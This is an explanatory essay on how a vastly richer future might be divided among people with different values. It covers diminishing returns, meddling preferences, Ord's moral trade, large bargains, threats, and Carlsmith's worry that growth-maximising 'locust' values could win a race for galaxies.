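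The lower bound covers only those who receive a share of the future and can defend it. Animals, people born later and any conscious beings that an owner creates receive none. Carlsmith agrees that people should expect poor treatment if those with nearly all the power don't care about them, so an even balance among the powerful would not be enough to protect everyone else.

### What a smaller share costs

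An equal share could be far better than the present and still feel like a disaster to someone who wanted everything. The size of the loss depends on how quickly extra resources become less useful. If Maya's utility is the natural logarithm of her resources, R, halving them lowers her utility by ln R − ln(R/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69, however much she had. If her utility is R itself, halving her resources halves her utility.

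The table counts resources in multiples of today's average share.

| Maya's resources | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 13.1 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1 million |
| 8 quadrillion (a million for each of 8 billion people) | 36.6 | 8 quadrillion |

With logarithmic utility, half of Maya's equal share of a million units gives her 95% of the gain from the full share. The full share gives her 38% of the gain from owning the entire universe. With linear utility, it gives her about one eight-billionth of that gain.

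Whether people would rather share or fight also depends on how their utility grows with resources. Suppose Maya and Tom can split a million units evenly or go to war. Each is equally likely to win the war, which would leave the loser with one unit and the winner with the rest. With logarithmic utility, Maya gets a utility of 13.1 from the split and an average of 6.9 from the war. With linear utility, she gets about 500,000 either way, so only the damage a war would do gives her a reason to avoid it.

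Most people's personal wants are much closer to the logarithmic case, since each extra unit of consumption adds less than the last. But Forethought argues that very rich people would spend most of their resources on the want that is hardest to satisfy. Suppose Maya's utility is ln c + g/100, where c is what she spends on her own comfort and g is what she spends on monuments to herself. She spends on comfort until c reaches 100, when another unit adds only 1/100 to her utility, the same as a unit spent on monuments. If she has a million units, the other 999,900 go to monuments. A preference that hardly affects her today would then determine nearly all her spending, and halving her resources would roughly halve what she spends on monuments.

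Altruists can hope that their own cause will replace the monuments, since there is almost no limit to how many people one could help. Forethought thinks great wealth would probably increase the share that goes to altruism, but finds little sign of this among today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Selfish wants can also be unlimited, such as a wish to collect galaxies.

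If Maya's utility is linear, an equal share is still better for her than the present, because she has a million times as much as before, but the gap between her share and her ideal is enormous.

### Neighbours and rivals

People care about what happens in other people's parts of the universe as well as their own. Carlsmith calls wishes about what others do in their own space "meddling preferences". In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines a friendly, law-abiding community whose members spend their spare money on paperclips and keep warehouses full of them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors.

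An equal division of the future would frustrate people's wishes about how others live, but often no more than they are frustrated now. If Maya dislikes what Tom watches on television, his watching it in a distant galaxy would leave her no worse off than she is now.

The lower bound fails when what Maya objects to grows with Tom's resources. Suppose Maya gets 10 units of utility from her own life today and loses 5 because Tom keeps hens in miserable conditions. After the division, a millionfold increase in her resources adds 13.8 units, so she gets about 24 from her own life. But Tom now keeps a thousand times as many hens, which reduces her utility by 5,000. Her total falls from 5 to about −4,976 because extra comforts bring her diminishing returns, while each extra suffering hen matters to her as much as the last. People who care most about others are therefore the most likely to lose from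 an equal division.

One answer is to forbid cruelty everywhere. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies don't let people torture anyone in their own homes, and expects we will need similar rules if people can create conscious beings on their computers. But Maya and Tom disagree about whether hens count, so they would also disagree about the rule.

The desire to outrank others raises a different problem, because equal shares would remove the advantage of being first. Suppose that each person in a group of ten gains 1 unit of utility for everyone they outrank and loses 1 for everyone who outranks them. The richest has ten times the average wealth and gets 9 units from being first. Equal shares would make everyone tie, and this person would lose those 9 units. If their resources also grew 100,000-fold, they would gain 11.5 units under logarithmic utility and end up 2.5 ahead. But if they compared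 themselves with a hundred people, they would lose far more from the tie than they gained from the extra resources.

The poorest person in the circle gains on both counts. An equal division can't give everyone a high rank, but the average score for rank stays at zero. Goetz's readers also suggested giving everybody artificial companions to outrank. This would please only those who don't mind having inferiors created for them, and the companions might deserve shares of their own.

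### Trade between moral views

Maya could also pay Tom to treat his hens better. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives that name to exchanges that are possible only because people's moral views differ. In his first example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the trade makes the world better.

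Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to the charity Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two donations as worth a net $500 to her side, so she should still accept if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign.

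A coin toss can let people with different values cooperate when neither would agree to just work on the other's project. Suppose Maya and Tom each achieve 5 units of good, by their own standards, when they work alone on their own projects. If both work on the same project, its owner gets 12 and the other gets 4. Neither will simply join the other, because 4 is less than 5. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 8 on average, which is more than they would get alone.

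Ord identifies two problems of trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can check or secure with a deposit. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have stopped without the payment, which even Paul may not know. Offers of payment could also lead people to start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers made things worse overall. This may be too optimistic, because an offer can benefit the person who makes it while encouraging others to hold out for payment.

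Markets for moral trade have been small. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, and thousands of people posted offers. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, probably for legal reasons.

Ord also stresses that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it. If Maya and Tom agree to something that a third person thinks is terrible, that person may be worse off by their own standards. He expects trades that outsiders welcome to outweigh such cases, as long as people of all views take part.

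### When bargains capture most of the value

Forethought considers much larger bargains, in which whole groups divide up the future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while a small minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get almost everything they want, because the majority has little use for the other galaxies and the minority would give up only one.

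Groups that want the same resources can still do well if one project serves them both. Suppose one group values only bliss and another only wisdom. If each builds its own society with half the resources, each gets 50% of its ideal. If making beings both blissful and wise takes only slightly more resources than giving them one of those traits, a shared society might give each group 90%.

Bargaining helps least when each group has unlimited wants and only one specific way to satisfy them. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both value worship but follow different gods. No act of worship serves both, so neither can do much better than keep their own half. Claudia, who cares about the environment, might reach a better deal with either of them. People with similar values can therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different ones, much as Maya and Tom could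 swap tea for chocolate only because their tastes differed.

The timing of the bargain, the distribution of power and the rules also matter. People who are still fairly poor may settle for modest comforts, but once they are rich they may want galaxies. If a few people hold all the power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. And a majority could ban things that it dislikes slightly but a minority values enormously.

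MacAskill once expected that, if humanity survived, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, then lowered it to between 5% and 10%. He therefore still expects the future to fall far short of the best possible one, though not necessarily to be worse than the present.

### Threats

A bargain leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal. A threat weakens this protection by making the outcome without a deal worse. Suppose Tom, who doesn't care about hens, says he will build an especially cruel farm unless Maya gives him 20 units of resources. The farm would be useless to him and would take 1 unit of his resources to build.

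| | Tom | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Tom makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Maya pays | +20 | −20 |
| Maya refuses and Tom backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Maya refuses and Tom builds the farm | −1 | −100 |

If Maya thinks Tom will carry out the threat, her best option is to give in. If Tom knows she will never give in, he has no reason to make the threat. But both might commit themselves in advance, Tom to carrying out his threats and Maya to refusing them. Tom would then build the farm, and the result would be Pareto-worse than if they had never met.

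People also hurt one another for revenge or to deter others. Sanctions can lead to blockades and then to war, with each side choosing actions because those actions hurt the other. People who do this are optimising against someone else's preferences, and they do it more effectively when they know those preferences better. If Maya tells Tom how much she cares about hens, he can more easily trade with her, but also threaten her. But cruelty invites retaliation, and people have often agreed to limit it, as in the laws of war.

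Forethought warns that even rare threats could do enormous damage if bad things are much worse than good things are good. Suppose people use 99% of all resources for good things and 1% to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as each other unit does good, the total value is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and they aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. They think that if threats were prevented, compromise would lead to a nearly ideal future on most of the moral views they consider, but not on those where value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

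### Values built for growth

Even without threats, some values may do better in competition than others. In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith separates this problem from arms races and similar traps, which everyone involved would rather escape by agreement. The problem is harder when a competitor likes competing and so doesn't want to stop.

His main example is a group with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most other groups can copy one another's strategies. A group that wants happiness and a group that wants paperclips can gather resources the same way and differ only in how they use them. But the locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. If everyone sets out from the same place and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, even this small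 advantage could win the locusts every galaxy. They also can't be persuaded to slow down, because they value speed itself.

A group that will lie, exploit people or act without thinking may also beat one that won't. Carlsmith gives these as ways that good values might lose, and doesn't claim that they must. Much depends on whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to attack. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and estimates that leaving the locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about warfare in space.

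He also doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and intelligent beings might be conscious. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. But he thinks the risk of something much worse is high enough that we shouldn't allow unlimited competition.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how fast they can grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this control, and the prospect frightens him. An authority strong enough to find and stop locusts everywhere could also impose its own values on everyone else.
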